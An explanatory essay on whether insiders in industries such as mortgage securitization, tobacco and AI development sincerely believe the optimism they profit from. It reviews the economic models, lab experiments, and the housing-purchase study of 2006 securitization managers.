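# Do insiders believe the optimism that pays them? Evidence from financial bubbles, tobacco, fossil fuels and AI developers

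## The question and how private belief can be tested

Insiders are people whose jobs give them better information about an asset or product than the public has, and whose pay rises when other people are optimistic about it. Examples include mortgage bankers before 2008, tobacco and oil executives, and the staff of companies that develop AI. Their financial interest gives outsiders a reason to discount what they say. How much to discount it depends on the insiders' private belief, meaning what they think is likely to be true, regardless of what they say in public or do on an employer's behalf.

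In the historical cases, some insiders seem to have shared their industry's optimism and others did not. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks and lenders pooled home loans and sold investors claims on the payments, a business known as securitization. The economists Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked public property records and found that managers in this business had kept buying houses for themselves. This is evidence against the view, held by many people after the crash, that the managers had seen it coming. Scientists inside the tobacco companies, however, accepted from the 1950s that smoking was dangerous, while the companies told customers for decades that nobody had proved it.

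### Four explanations

An insider who sounds optimistic may be lying. Knowing denial means publicly rejecting or playing down a risk that one privately accepts, and most people have this in mind when they ask whether the bankers knew. Cheng thinks this question leaves something out. He suggests in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* asking instead whether the bankers got caught up in the hype and so missed warning signs they might otherwise have seen.

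An insider's optimism may be motivated belief, a sincere belief that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models this formally. People in the model feel some of the pleasure or dread of the future in advance, and they choose how to interpret and recall public news about it. Such a person has seen the warning but is not lying when he says that all is well.

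An insider can also make an honest error, sincerely holding a false belief that reward did not influence. Cheng and colleagues allow that a manager who rationally processed all the available information might still have failed to identify the bubble.

Selection, by contrast, can make a firm optimistic without changing anyone's mind. Optimists apply for jobs in an industry and stay, while doubters go elsewhere. This explains why the staff is optimistic, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right.

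The four explanations lead to different expectations about what insiders do privately, what they write to each other, and what happens once they no longer profit from the optimism.

| Explanation | Private conduct | Internal records | After the reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing denial | Insiders avoid, sell or hedge the asset, or do not use the product | Plain statements of the risk contradict the public line | The story can change at once, unless fear of lawsuits keeps it in place |
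| Motivated belief | Insiders buy as believers do, and more so where pay depends more on optimism | Warnings arrive, and people explain them away or stop asking | Belief weakens, perhaps slowly |
| Honest error | Insiders act like outsiders who have the same information | People weigh the warnings fairly, and forecasts err in both directions | Nothing changes until new facts arrive |
| Selection | Insiders were already acting on their optimism before they took the job | Most staff agree, and doubters leave | Optimists keep their view after they go |

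Real companies will contain a mix of these cases, and some of these expectations are much easier to check than others. Private conduct can distinguish knowing denial from the rest, but it does little to separate motivated belief from honest error, since people in either group would buy a house during a bubble. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, which can detect that managers were unaware of the bubble but not why.

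Separating motivated belief from honest error requires comparing insiders with people who had similar information but no stake in optimism. A preliminary draft of the housing study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), includes something close to this comparison. Real-estate lawyers, whom the draft describes as a sophisticated outside group, did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. This suggests that useful information was available, though the lawyers may also have differed from the managers in other ways.

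Insiders' behaviour after the reward for optimism ends is often the hardest evidence to interpret, although in principle it should be the most revealing. The reward usually ends because the bubble has burst or the lawsuits have begun, so insiders lose their motive for optimism at about the same time as they learn many new facts. An employee who leaves while the industry is still booming is a better test case. Even then, researchers would want to know what the person thought before being hired, because someone who always had doubts could be mistaken for someone who changed their mind.

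### Why public statements do not settle it

All four explanations predict that insiders will sound optimistic in public. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of AIG Financial Products, part of the insurer AIG, said on an earnings call that he could not see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on certain mortgage-linked deals. Cheng and colleagues cite the remark as anecdotal evidence of distorted belief. A few pages later they mention Cassano again, noting a growing view that he knew about the problems in housing. The quotation is consistent with both readings, and more quotations like it would not show which is right.

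Public pessimism is better evidence of what an insider believes than public optimism, because an insider who warns against the product normally gives something up by doing so. For the optimistic majority, evidence of private belief has to come from sources other than their statements to customers, investors and regulators.

### The own-account test

One source of evidence is how insiders handle their own money, home, health or career. An own-account test infers private belief from decisions such as whether a banker buys property, a cigarette executive smokes, or an engineer keeps shares he could sell. The employer doesn't pay for these choices, and the insider bears the loss if they go wrong.

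Home purchases are a good test of private belief because a home is a large part of most households' wealth, even for well-paid financial staff, so buyers have a strong reason to use what they know. Cheng and colleagues prefer homes to shares in the insider's own company because loyalty to the employer may affect the decision to hold those shares. Public records also cover people who did not buy, which matters because insiders who recognized the bubble might have responded by staying put.

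It is hard to infer beliefs from house purchases because people buy for many reasons, such as having children, liking the view, wanting to impress colleagues or having just received a large bonus. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the housing study "somewhat flimsy". If people who expected prices to fall were buying anyway, as the headline suggests, a purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer expected.

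The researchers anticipated much of this. They concentrated on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive ones, since the timing of a first purchase depends heavily on stage of life. They also used control groups of comparable people who lacked the insiders' information or incentive. One group was share analysts who did not cover housebuilders but worked for similar financial firms, and so probably had good years too. The researchers could not observe a household's whole balance sheet. A manager might have bought a house and bet against housing shares to offset the risk, although they argue that such hedges were costly and imprecise.

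A house purchase is also evidence only of what someone expects of house prices where he buys, not of what he thought of loans to borrowers with poor credit in another state. A manager could have been confident about prices in his own neighborhood and still have thought little of the securities he worked with. Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis does not isolate beliefs about the market for those loans.

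### How much a purchase proves

A little arithmetic shows how much weight one purchase can carry. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that a mortgage manager either believes that house prices will hold up or doubts it, and that in a given year 12% of believers and 4% of doubters would buy a second home. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says:

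odds of belief after the purchase = odds before × (12% ÷ 4%)

The purchase therefore triples the odds that the manager believes. An observer who began at even odds, or 50%, ends at three to one, or 75%. A more suspicious observer who began at 20% ends at about 43% and can still reasonably think the manager doubts. The absence of a purchase hardly matters, because 88% of believers and 96% of doubters would not have bought. It moves the first observer only from 50% to about 48%.

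Suppose a bonus leaves the believers' rate at 12% but raises the doubters' rate to 8%, because some doubters who want a beach house can now afford one. The purchase then multiplies the odds of belief by 1.5, and the even-handed observer reaches 60% instead of 75%. If the bonus raised the doubters' rate to 12%, the purchase would carry no information about belief. The multiplier is the ratio between the two rates, so a bonus that added four percentage points to both groups, giving 16% and 8%, would still cut it from three to two.

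The same problem takes a different form in studies, which look at groups. Suppose 10% of a group of managers buy second homes in a year. Without the bonus, believers buy at a rate of 12% and doubters at 4%, so the 10% figure implies that 75% of the managers are believers. If the bonus raises the doubters' rate to 8%, the same figure implies that only half are believers.

A control group helps with part of this problem. Suppose that 9% of share analysts buy. If they received the same bonus as the managers and it affected them in the same way, a larger share of managers than analysts must be believers, whatever the exact shares are. But if only the managers received the bonus, half of them are believers against 62.5% of the analysts, even though a larger share of managers bought. The comparison therefore depends on the two groups having had similar windfalls, which is worth checking in any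 own-account study before looking at the headline difference.

Another limitation of a control group is that it shows only whether insiders were more or less confident than other people, not how confident they were. If everyone was equally confident, the comparison will show no difference, even if that confidence was high. Finding no difference still counts against the idea that insiders had special foresight.

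### Internal records

The other main source is internal records, which are memos, messages, models and studies that people produced for use inside an organisation and that later became public, usually through a lawsuit. They are much more precise than evidence such as a house purchase, from which a belief has to be inferred, because people can state a belief outright in a memo, with a name and date attached. They were also often writing without outside readers in mind.

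The weakness of documents is that each records only the view of whoever wrote it, and perhaps of those who replied. After the housing crash, civil lawsuits turned up e-mails that derided mortgage securities as garbage. Cheng and colleagues observe that these came from people who issued complex mortgage-backed products, and rarely from top executives. The e-mails are good evidence of what their writers believed, but weaker evidence of what thousands of unquoted colleagues believed, because lawyers building a case pick the most damaging lines.

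Companies also control part of what outsiders can read. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* draws on an archive of litigation documents that legal settlements and a court ruling forced cigarette makers to publish. The companies still withhold some key papers under claims of privilege and confidentiality, including drafts of presentations they gave to a scientific working group. The absence of doubts from an archive is therefore poor evidence that nobody had any. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also stop writing their doubts down.

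Documents can also show that a company knew something without showing that a particular person believed it. Suppose a chemist reports a carcinogen in the product, her manager files the report, and a press officer who has never seen it announces that the science is unsettled. The announcement is misleading, and the company had the means to know better, but the press officer was sincere, the chemist said nothing in public, and the manager may never have read the press release. A court may have good reason to hold the company responsible for failing to connect the report with the announcement. To establish what each person believed, however, a researcher has to find out who read which documents, and when.

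The two tests have different weaknesses, so it is useful to use both. Own-account behaviour can be studied across hundreds of people, but it is only a rough guide to what they believed. Internal records can show exactly what someone believed without showing how many others agreed. When the tests disagree, as they seem to for mortgage finance, it is probably because they concern different people or different propositions. For example, a trader can think one bundle of loans is worthless and still expect house prices in general to rise.

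### Why the answer matters

Forcing insiders to disclose what they know is useful if they know their public claims are too optimistic, but if they are sincerely wrong, they will disclose the same optimism. It is also easier to hold people legally liable for claims they knew were false than for honest mistakes.

The case against the cigarette companies shows that the law can act against denial, though slowly. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts that the US Department of Justice sued the companies under racketeering law in 1999, and that Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them in 2006 to publish corrective statements about their deceptive practices. After years of appeals, the first corrective advertisements appeared in major newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017.

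The law gives sincere mistakes more protection. In a 2005 share offering, the pharmacy services company Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later alleged that the company had taken kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief turns out to be wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

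The protection has limits. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of the decision (2015), an opinion can imply that the speaker has made certain inquiries or has certain knowledge, and it may mislead if the speaker leaves out that the facts are otherwise. Knowing of one fact that points the other way is not enough to make the opinion misleading. Sincerity is also no defence for false statements of fact in the documents that companies file when they sell securities to the public, because liability for those is strict, as the law firm CMS explains in *Omnicare*.

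California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), includes a version of this distinction. It bars developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, but exempts statements that were in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill.

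The exemption requires good faith and reasonableness, and motivated belief may meet only the first condition. An executive who has persuaded himself that a model is safe speaks in good faith when he says so. Whether he was also reasonable depends on what his staff had told him and what he did about it, so a regulator would need the internal records even after establishing that he was sincere.

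## How reward could change belief: models and experiments

Motivated belief needs a mechanism more than the other three explanations do. It is harder to explain why people would fool themselves for money than why they would lie for it, because someone who misjudges a risk usually suffers for the mistake. Economists have written models in which self-deception can still benefit a person overall, and experimenters have tested whether people change their minds when they are given a reason to prefer one conclusion.

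### Bénabou's model of shared denial

Bénabou imagines a group of people with a joint project, such as the staff of a bank that has adopted a risky strategy. Each person either goes ahead with the project, at a personal cost c, or holds back. Going ahead might mean working long hours on it or buying more of an asset. Each person eventually receives:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

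Effort is 1 for people who go ahead with the project and 0 for those who hold back. The project's value, θ, can be negative. A person's outcome depends on his own choice with weight α and on his colleagues' choices with weight 1 − α.

Everyone then sees the same piece of news about the project. With probability q the news is good and θ takes a high value, θH; otherwise it is bad and θ takes a low value, θL. Each person next decides, consciously or not, whether to accept bad news or deny it, which in the model means remembering it as good news. People might do this by explaining the warning away or by avoiding colleagues who would bring it up. Keeping the bad news out of mind takes effort and causes stress, which the model counts as a separate loss, m.

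People then decide whether to go ahead, given what they now believe, and live with their expectations until the project pays off. This wait makes denial attractive. In Bénabou's model, s is the weight on the hope or dread people feel while they wait. If s were zero, nobody would deny anything, because a false belief would only lead to bad decisions.

Self-deception has a limit here too, because a person who knows he tends to brush off bad news can't fully trust his memories of good news. If he always brushes off bad news, he learns nothing from remembering good news and falls back on the original probability q.

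### A numerical case

Suppose five colleagues share equally in a project, so α is 0.2. The project is worth 10 if it is sound and −10 if it isn't, and the probability of good news is 80%. Going ahead costs 1, denial costs 0.5, and s is 0.3. These numbers are invented, and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones to keep the sums short.

If the news is bad and the other four accept it, they hold back, and the fifth person can hold back too and get 0. If he denies the news and goes ahead, he loses 0.5 for the denial, 1 for going ahead, and 2 because his own fifth of the effort goes into a bad project. He gains 3 from looking forward to a payoff of 10. His total is −0.5, so he is better off accepting the news.

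Now suppose the other four deny the news and go ahead. Their choice makes the fifth person lose 8, whatever he believes. If he accepts the news, dreading that loss takes away another 2.4, for a total of −10.4. If he joins the denial, he loses the same 1.5 as before, and the loss of 8 grows to 10. But he expects an average payoff of 6 (an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −10, since he can't fully trust his memory), and looking forward to it adds 1.8, for a total of −9.7.

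| | Colleagues accept the bad news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts it | 0 | −10.4 |
| He denies it | −0.5 | −9.7 |

The same person therefore adopts the realism or denial of whichever group he is in. No one in either group would gain by changing his mind alone, although people in the group in denial are all far worse off than the realists, even counting the pleasure they get from hoping.

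Denial is contagious in this example because θL is negative. Colleagues who ignore the warning do damage, so the truth becomes harder to face as more of them ignore it. If the project were still worth something to the group in bad times, their enthusiasm would make the bad news less bad for him, and he would have less reason to avoid it. Bénabou puts ordinary mortgages and loans to safe companies in this milder category. His examples of contagious denial include Enron, Lehman Brothers and AIG.

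For the group to be able to settle into either pattern, colleagues' mistakes have to do enough damage. The condition is:

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to one person. In the example, it is 8 and the left-hand side is 4. When the condition holds, shared realism and shared denial are both stable over a range of s, here from 0.25 to 0.35. Everyone accepts the news below that range and denies it above.

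Nobody can observe s from outside, which weakens the model as an explanation of any particular disaster. If a bank ignored warnings, one can always suppose that its staff cared enough about hope to do so. Researchers can test the model only through factors that vary and that they can measure, such as how much of a person's wealth depends on the firm.

### When a pleasant belief costs too much

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, also assume that people enjoy anticipating a good future, but they leave out the news and the denial. They ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average happiness over his lifetime, including the pleasure of anticipation. They calculate this average using the true probabilities of what will happen to him. Optimistic beliefs increase the pleasure of anticipation but also lead to worse decisions, because he acts on them.

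A little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. Someone who moves slightly away from the best possible decision loses almost nothing, while even a slight bias brings pleasure. Suppose that overrating the chance of success by x percentage points brings 10x units of pleasure and loses x² units through bad decisions. One point of bias brings 10 units and loses 1. The best bias is five points, which brings 50 units and loses 25, and at ten points the net gain is zero. If mistakes did twice as much harm, the best bias would be two and a half points.

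Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that, in practice, people might start with a hopeful guess and think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. They point out that weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions. Expertise does not protect every insider equally against excess optimism, because a salesman, unlike a forecaster, may be wrong without suffering for it as long as customers keep buying.

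People in the model also act on what they believe. In the portfolio version, someone who would buy a risky asset if his beliefs were rational either buys more of it than he should or bets against it. He can't enjoy believing that he will be rich while saving as though he won't be. The own-account test depends on people acting on their beliefs in this way.

The two models predict different levels of agreement among colleagues. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical people trade an asset whose gains and losses cancel out across the economy. Some become optimistic and others pessimistic, so they bet against each other. In Bénabou's model, people's beliefs converge when their mistakes hurt one another. An industry in which nearly everyone is optimistic therefore fits his model better, though selection could also explain the agreement.

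### Predictions for field data

People should be more biased toward a belief when their livelihood depends on it. In the asset-market version of Bénabou's model, the more people have already invested, the more they gain by ignoring a warning, because accepting it means admitting a larger loss. Bénabou counts skills that are useful in only one industry as such an investment. A researcher could compare staff in the same firm who have different amounts at stake, but people partly choose their stakes. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, according to a press account that Bénabou cites, and most never moved out of it although they could have done so at nearly any point. Owning the stock may have strengthened their faith in the company, or they may have kept it because they already had that faith.

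People should also distort their beliefs more when they can do little about the outcome. If the person in the numerical example works alone (α = 1), he bears the whole loss of 10 from going ahead. Denial leaves him with −8.5, compared with 0 if he accepts the facts, so he accepts them. A clerk in a large firm who correctly sees that the strategy will fail can avoid only his own small contribution to the loss. Bénabou therefore expects shared denial in close-knit groups that are hard to leave.

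Bénabou's model also predicts, more distinctively, that the influence of colleagues should reverse depending on whether their optimism is harmful or helpful. Denial should spread through a unit that could ruin the firm, but not through one whose worst case is a mediocre year. People in the same office may think alike because they read the same reports or because the firm hired people of one type, but neither explanation implies this reversal. Bénabou expects influence to run mainly from managers to workers, since a worker can lose his job because of a manager's delusions, while the reverse is rarely true. Researchers could check this when a manager is replaced.

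In this model, sufficiently alarming news can end a shared delusion by making it too harmful to go ahead. It can also frighten a previously realistic group into denial if its members' outcomes depend heavily on one another. A field study that found denial rising or falling as warnings mounted would therefore not refute the model unless it had also measured how much the group's members depended on each other.

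Brunnermeier and Parker's model suggests that optimism should be strongest where being wrong does the believer least harm, so a banker might judge a client's securities less accurately than his own house. If so, own-account tests look for motivated belief where it should be relatively weak. Optimism that persists there is notable, but a banker's prudence with his own money wouldn't rule out self-deception at work.

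### Debaters who did not choose their side

In all of these field comparisons, people who stand to gain from optimism may have been optimists first. An experimenter can rule this out by assigning the incentive at random. Any average difference in belief afterwards, allowing for chance, must then come from the incentive. This separates conversion, where the role changes what people believe, from selection, where optimists end up in the role.

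Competitive debates assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. Their 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. For each debate, the organisers announced the motion, drew sides and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters filled in a survey just before they spoke and another after the debate.

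In one set of questions, debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement that helped one side was true. For example, for a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen area. In another question, they estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win at least half of the parallel debates, excluding their own so that their answers would not simply reflect confidence in their own skill. Debaters had a better chance of winning a cash prize the closer their stated probability was to the truth.

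Before learning the motions, debaters on the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing a motion put about 7 percentage points more probability than their opponents on the facts that suited it, and were about 6 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. After an hour of hearing the other team's arguments, these gaps were about 5 and 8 points. In the online tournaments, the factual gap on the second day was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debates, even though the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between.

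The effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and absent on a few other motions. Debaters with more experience than the median showed a factual gap of about 4 points, against 10 for the others. Experience made no difference to their confidence that their side had the better case, and that confidence is perhaps closer than the factual beliefs to what an insider believes about a product.

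Schwardmann and colleagues also tested whether larger rewards for accuracy would bring the two sides' beliefs closer together, as one would expect from Brunnermeier and Parker's model. In the online tournaments, they set the prize at either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but the estimates were so uncertain that the fall may have been due to chance.

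Even with the tenfold increase in the prize, bias cost debaters little. The researchers compared them with the tournament's adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. Adjudicators had a 69% chance of winning the prize and debaters about 65%. At those odds, bias cost a debater roughly 19 cents with the small prize and €2 with the large one. Someone buying a house at the top of a bubble has far more money at stake, and so a stronger reason to reconsider.

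Wishful thinking may not explain the whole effect. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. A person who spends the day building the case for a product may fail to allow for how one-sided his material is. His pay would still have changed his belief, because it determined what he worked on, but this could have happened without hope or dread.

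### Money for convincing others

The debaters competed mostly for status, so their case is only an analogy for pay. In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) offered money instead. Their subjects took an intelligence test, and the experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Before anyone tried to persuade others, all subjects privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. In a sample of 688 people, the prospect of persuading raised these estimates by an average of 6 percentage points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is similar to the effect on debaters' factual beliefs.

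Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same tendency in a related experiment. People who expected to have to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that was likely to bring good news. Similarly, an executive whose internal records show no bad reports may have arranged not to receive any. The effect on belief was small, however. An online study by the same team, with 600 participants, moved estimates by 0.65 of a correct answer on a scale of 31, according to a survey of earlier experiments by Schwardmann and colleagues.

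Opinions of one's own intelligence are also very different from opinions of a mortgage bond. A financial advice game by Chen and Gesche, described in the same survey, is a closer parallel. Advisers who were offered a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than advisers who were not. This was an own-account test with only 99 people, but the result is what we would expect from motivated belief.

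A stake in the outcome can have a similar effect when there is nobody to persuade. Bénabou describes an experiment in which Guy Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them to predict it accurately. Their predictions leaned towards the price that would profit them. This setup is closer to the models, in which people care about what they will receive. Insiders normally have both a reason to persuade and a stake in the outcome, because they sell the product and hold jobs or shares that depend on it.

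In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked loan officers from commercial banks in India to assess loan applications under different pay schemes. Despite their experience in the job, the officers rated loans as less risky under permissive schemes, which rewarded lending with little regard to repayment, than under schemes that tied pay to how the loans performed. But a risk rating may also help an officer justify an approval they already want to give, so it is weaker evidence of private belief than a confidential answer given for an accuracy prize.

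### From the laboratory to a career

Published effects of this kind are probably too large. Schwardmann and colleagues report an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations across seven earlier laboratory studies. Their own average, across all three outcomes they measured, was about a fifth of that. They mention publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, as one possible reason. The only exact replication they knew of among those studies, by Hippel and Hoeppner in 2019, repeated a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which pairs of people bargained over an imaginary lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others learned afterward. Those who learned beforehand disagreed more about what settlement would be fair. The effects on the two main outcomes were 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations in the replication, compared with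 1.09 and 0.93 in the original.

The debaters' 7 points are the gap between two groups pulled in opposite directions. The adjudicators' factual beliefs lay roughly in the middle, so each side had moved only about 3.5 points from a neutral view. Suppose a mortgage manager would, without his job, have put the chance of a housing crash at 60%. A shift of that size would lower his estimate to about 56%, and he would still expect the crash. It could change the minds of people who were nearly undecided, and there may be many of them in a bubble, but it would not persuade a convinced pessimist to buy.

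Years in a job might change beliefs more than 15 minutes of preparation for a debate. During the debates, the gap in factual beliefs between debaters with different politics shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4, while the gap between the assigned sides largely held. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when a role keeps reinforcing it, and a salesman's role does so every working day. They speculate that self-persuasion explains why people who sold mortgage products did badly with their own homes. But a long career also brings losses and awkward facts that a two-day tournament does not, so the effect could equally wear off.

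None of these experiments varied whether a person's colleagues were in denial, so they didn't test how denial spreads within a firm. In Bénabou's model, that spread could turn a small individual bias into a whole firm ignoring its warnings. The evidence for this step has to come from the field.

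## Securitization managers' own homes, 2000 to 2010

Cheng and colleagues designed their housing study to test "full awareness", the view that managers knew during the boom that a large-scale housing crisis was both likely and imminent. A manager with vaguer worries would not count as fully aware.

### The people and the property records

The American Securitization Forum, the industry's main trade group, held its annual conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, the year house prices peaked. The conference website listed its 1,760 registrants. The researchers drew names at random from this list and added people from firms at the centre of the later crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, AIG and Countrywide. They went through 613 names to find 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgages and whom they could identify with confidence in public records.

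The managers came from 176 firms, and their most common titles were vice president, senior vice president and managing director. They bought, sold and priced claims on pools of mortgages. One of them ran a Wells Fargo group that traded home loans to riskier borrowers. The researchers chose people at this level over chief executives because they were closer to the housing market and made many of their firms' important decisions.

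LexisNexis, a commercial database of public records, showed which homes each person had owned, when they bought and sold them, and often the price and the mortgage. Cheng and colleagues also searched for homes in the name of a family trust or of a co-owner such as a spouse, according to their data appendix. Of the 400 managers, 58 never appeared as homeowners.

The researchers collected the same records for two control groups of 400 people each. The first group was share analysts from similar firms, who had more of their homes around New York than the managers did. The second was lawyers who did not specialize in property law, whom the researchers matched to the managers by age and location. The lawyers lived in the same housing markets as the managers but earned much less, and their incomes had not jumped during the boom.

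### Four ways to act on a warning

A manager who was fully aware of the bubble might have sold before the crash, so the researchers checked whether managers were more likely than the control groups to sell homes or move to cheaper ones in 2004–2006. This is a demanding test, because moving house is expensive and even someone who recognises a bubble may not know when it will burst. The test is less demanding for second homes, which owners can sell without moving.

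Managers who expected a crash could have stopped buying more housing without knowing when prices would fall, so the researchers also counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes.

Both of these counts might have missed someone who bought early and sold near the top. To check for this, the researchers calculated whether each person's trades had made or lost money overall.

Finally, some people want a better house whatever they expect prices to do. A manager who was fully aware of the bubble might still have bought one, but he would also have known that his bonus depended on the boom, so he should have chosen a cheaper house, relative to his current income, than he would have in normal times.

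### Sales and purchases during the boom

The table gives transactions per 100 homeowners. Sales include only homes that the owner did not replace within six months, and purchases include only second homes and moves to more expensive homes.

| Year | Managers' sales | Analysts' sales | Lawyers' sales | Managers' purchases | Analysts' purchases | Lawyers' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
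| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers as a group did not sell their homes early. They sold at a lower rate than the analysts in all three years, although the differences are small enough to be chance. In 2005, the 290 managers who owned homes sold about seven without buying a replacement.

The managers weren't cautious buyers either. The clearest gap is in 2005, when they bought second homes or traded up at a rate of 12.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts. The gap grows to 6.8 after adjusting for age and for whether people already owned more than one home, probably because more of the analysts owned several homes, and people who do tend to buy more often. The adjusted gap with the lawyers in 2005 was 3.7 and could be due to chance. In supplementary tests that pooled 2004 and 2005, Cheng and colleagues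 found that the managers made 5.2 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts and 3.6 more than the lawyers, differences that chance would not easily explain. Managers who did not yet own a home were no slower than the analysts to buy one.

These rates are based on few transactions. The 2005 figures come from about 35 purchases by managers and 19 by analysts. Cheng, Raina and Xiong's replication data (2014) are public, so other researchers can check how much the result depends on a few people.

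The managers also bought more than the analysts before the period that the researchers treat as the bubble. In 2002 the adjusted gap was 6.5 per 100 homeowners, almost as large as in 2005. Whatever made the managers more inclined to buy, whether rising pay or confidence in housing, was therefore already affecting them when prices were much lower.

Another check compared 78 managers with 136 analysts at the same 19 firms, in case some employers paid better or attracted people who liked property. The managers bought significantly more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but in 2004–2005 the gap was only 2.5 per 100 homeowners and could be due to chance. The study gives strong evidence that managers were no more careful than other people in finance, and weaker evidence that they were more enthusiastic at the height of the boom.

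### Southern California

House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 40% by the end of 2011. In New York they rose by about 110%, then fell by about 20%. If mortgage managers could recognise a bubble, those in Southern California should have been more careful than their colleagues in New York, because the bubble there was more obvious.

Securitization managers were less careful than analysts about buying homes. In 2004–2005, managers with homes in the New York area made 5.5 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there did. In Southern California the gap was 21.8. A direct estimate of the difference between the regions was 11.3, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

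Few analysts lived in Southern California, and the comparison there covers only 52 people across both groups, so the researchers also compared managers in the two regions with each other. The Californians bought significantly more second homes, by 8.4 per 100 homeowners, but the difference was no longer significant once moves to more expensive homes were included. The managers in the most overheated market at least showed no sign of special alarm. Many people there had just watched their neighbours get rich from property, which may have made the managers as optimistic as everyone else.

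### How the trades turned out

The researchers measured performance by comparing each person's return after the start of 2000 with the return they would have earned if they had not bought or sold any homes. Suppose someone starts with a house worth $400,000 and $600,000 in cash, and the house is worth $600,000 by the end of 2010. Ignoring interest, never trading would turn $1 million into $1.2 million, a return of 20%. If this person instead buys a second home for $500,000 in 2005 and it is worth $400,000 at the end of 2010, they end up with $1.1 million, a return of 10%, so trading lowered their return by 10 percentage points.

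Trading left all three groups worse off on this measure, by an average of 3.8 points for the managers and 2.0 for each control group. Adjusted for age, the managers' results were 2.7 points worse than the analysts', a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers', a gap that could be.

The size of these losses depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that everyone had enough cash in 2000 to pay for all their later purchases without borrowing. Under that assumption, housing made up only about a quarter of the managers' starting wealth. Halving everyone's starting wealth doubles the gap with the analysts to 5.5 points, without making it any more or less certain. The 2.7 points is therefore not a reliable measure of what a typical manager lost. The direction of the result is more informative, because people who foresaw the crash should have come out ahead.

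In a 2012 draft of the study, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the managers and either control group. They sampled only 207 managers for that draft and measured performance from 2004. Neither version gives any sign that the managers traded better than other people.

### Could informed managers have bought anyway?

Bonuses are the most obvious reason a manager might buy a house he expected to fall in value. Among people who bought homes, the managers' average income rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, from about $246,000 to $339,000, while the analysts' rose by 16%. Incomes varied so much within each group that the difference between these rises could be chance, but if it is real, larger windfalls might explain some of the managers' extra purchases.

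A manager who expected a crash to cut his income would have had reason to spend conservatively on a house. Suppose he earned $340,000 in 2005 but expected to earn $250,000 after a crash. A house costing 3.4 times his current income would cost more than 4.6 times his later income. On average, the managers didn't choose cheaper homes relative to their income. The homes they bought cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it. The analysts' ratio rose by about the same amount, from 2.9 to 3.1.

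These ratios are rough because the researchers took incomes from mortgage applications, which often leave out pay such as stock options, and could calculate the ratio for only 73 managers who bought during the boom. Bonuses therefore remain a plausible reason why managers bought more than analysts did. They are a weaker explanation for why people who foresaw a crash and the end of their bonuses would have spent as large a multiple of their pay as before.

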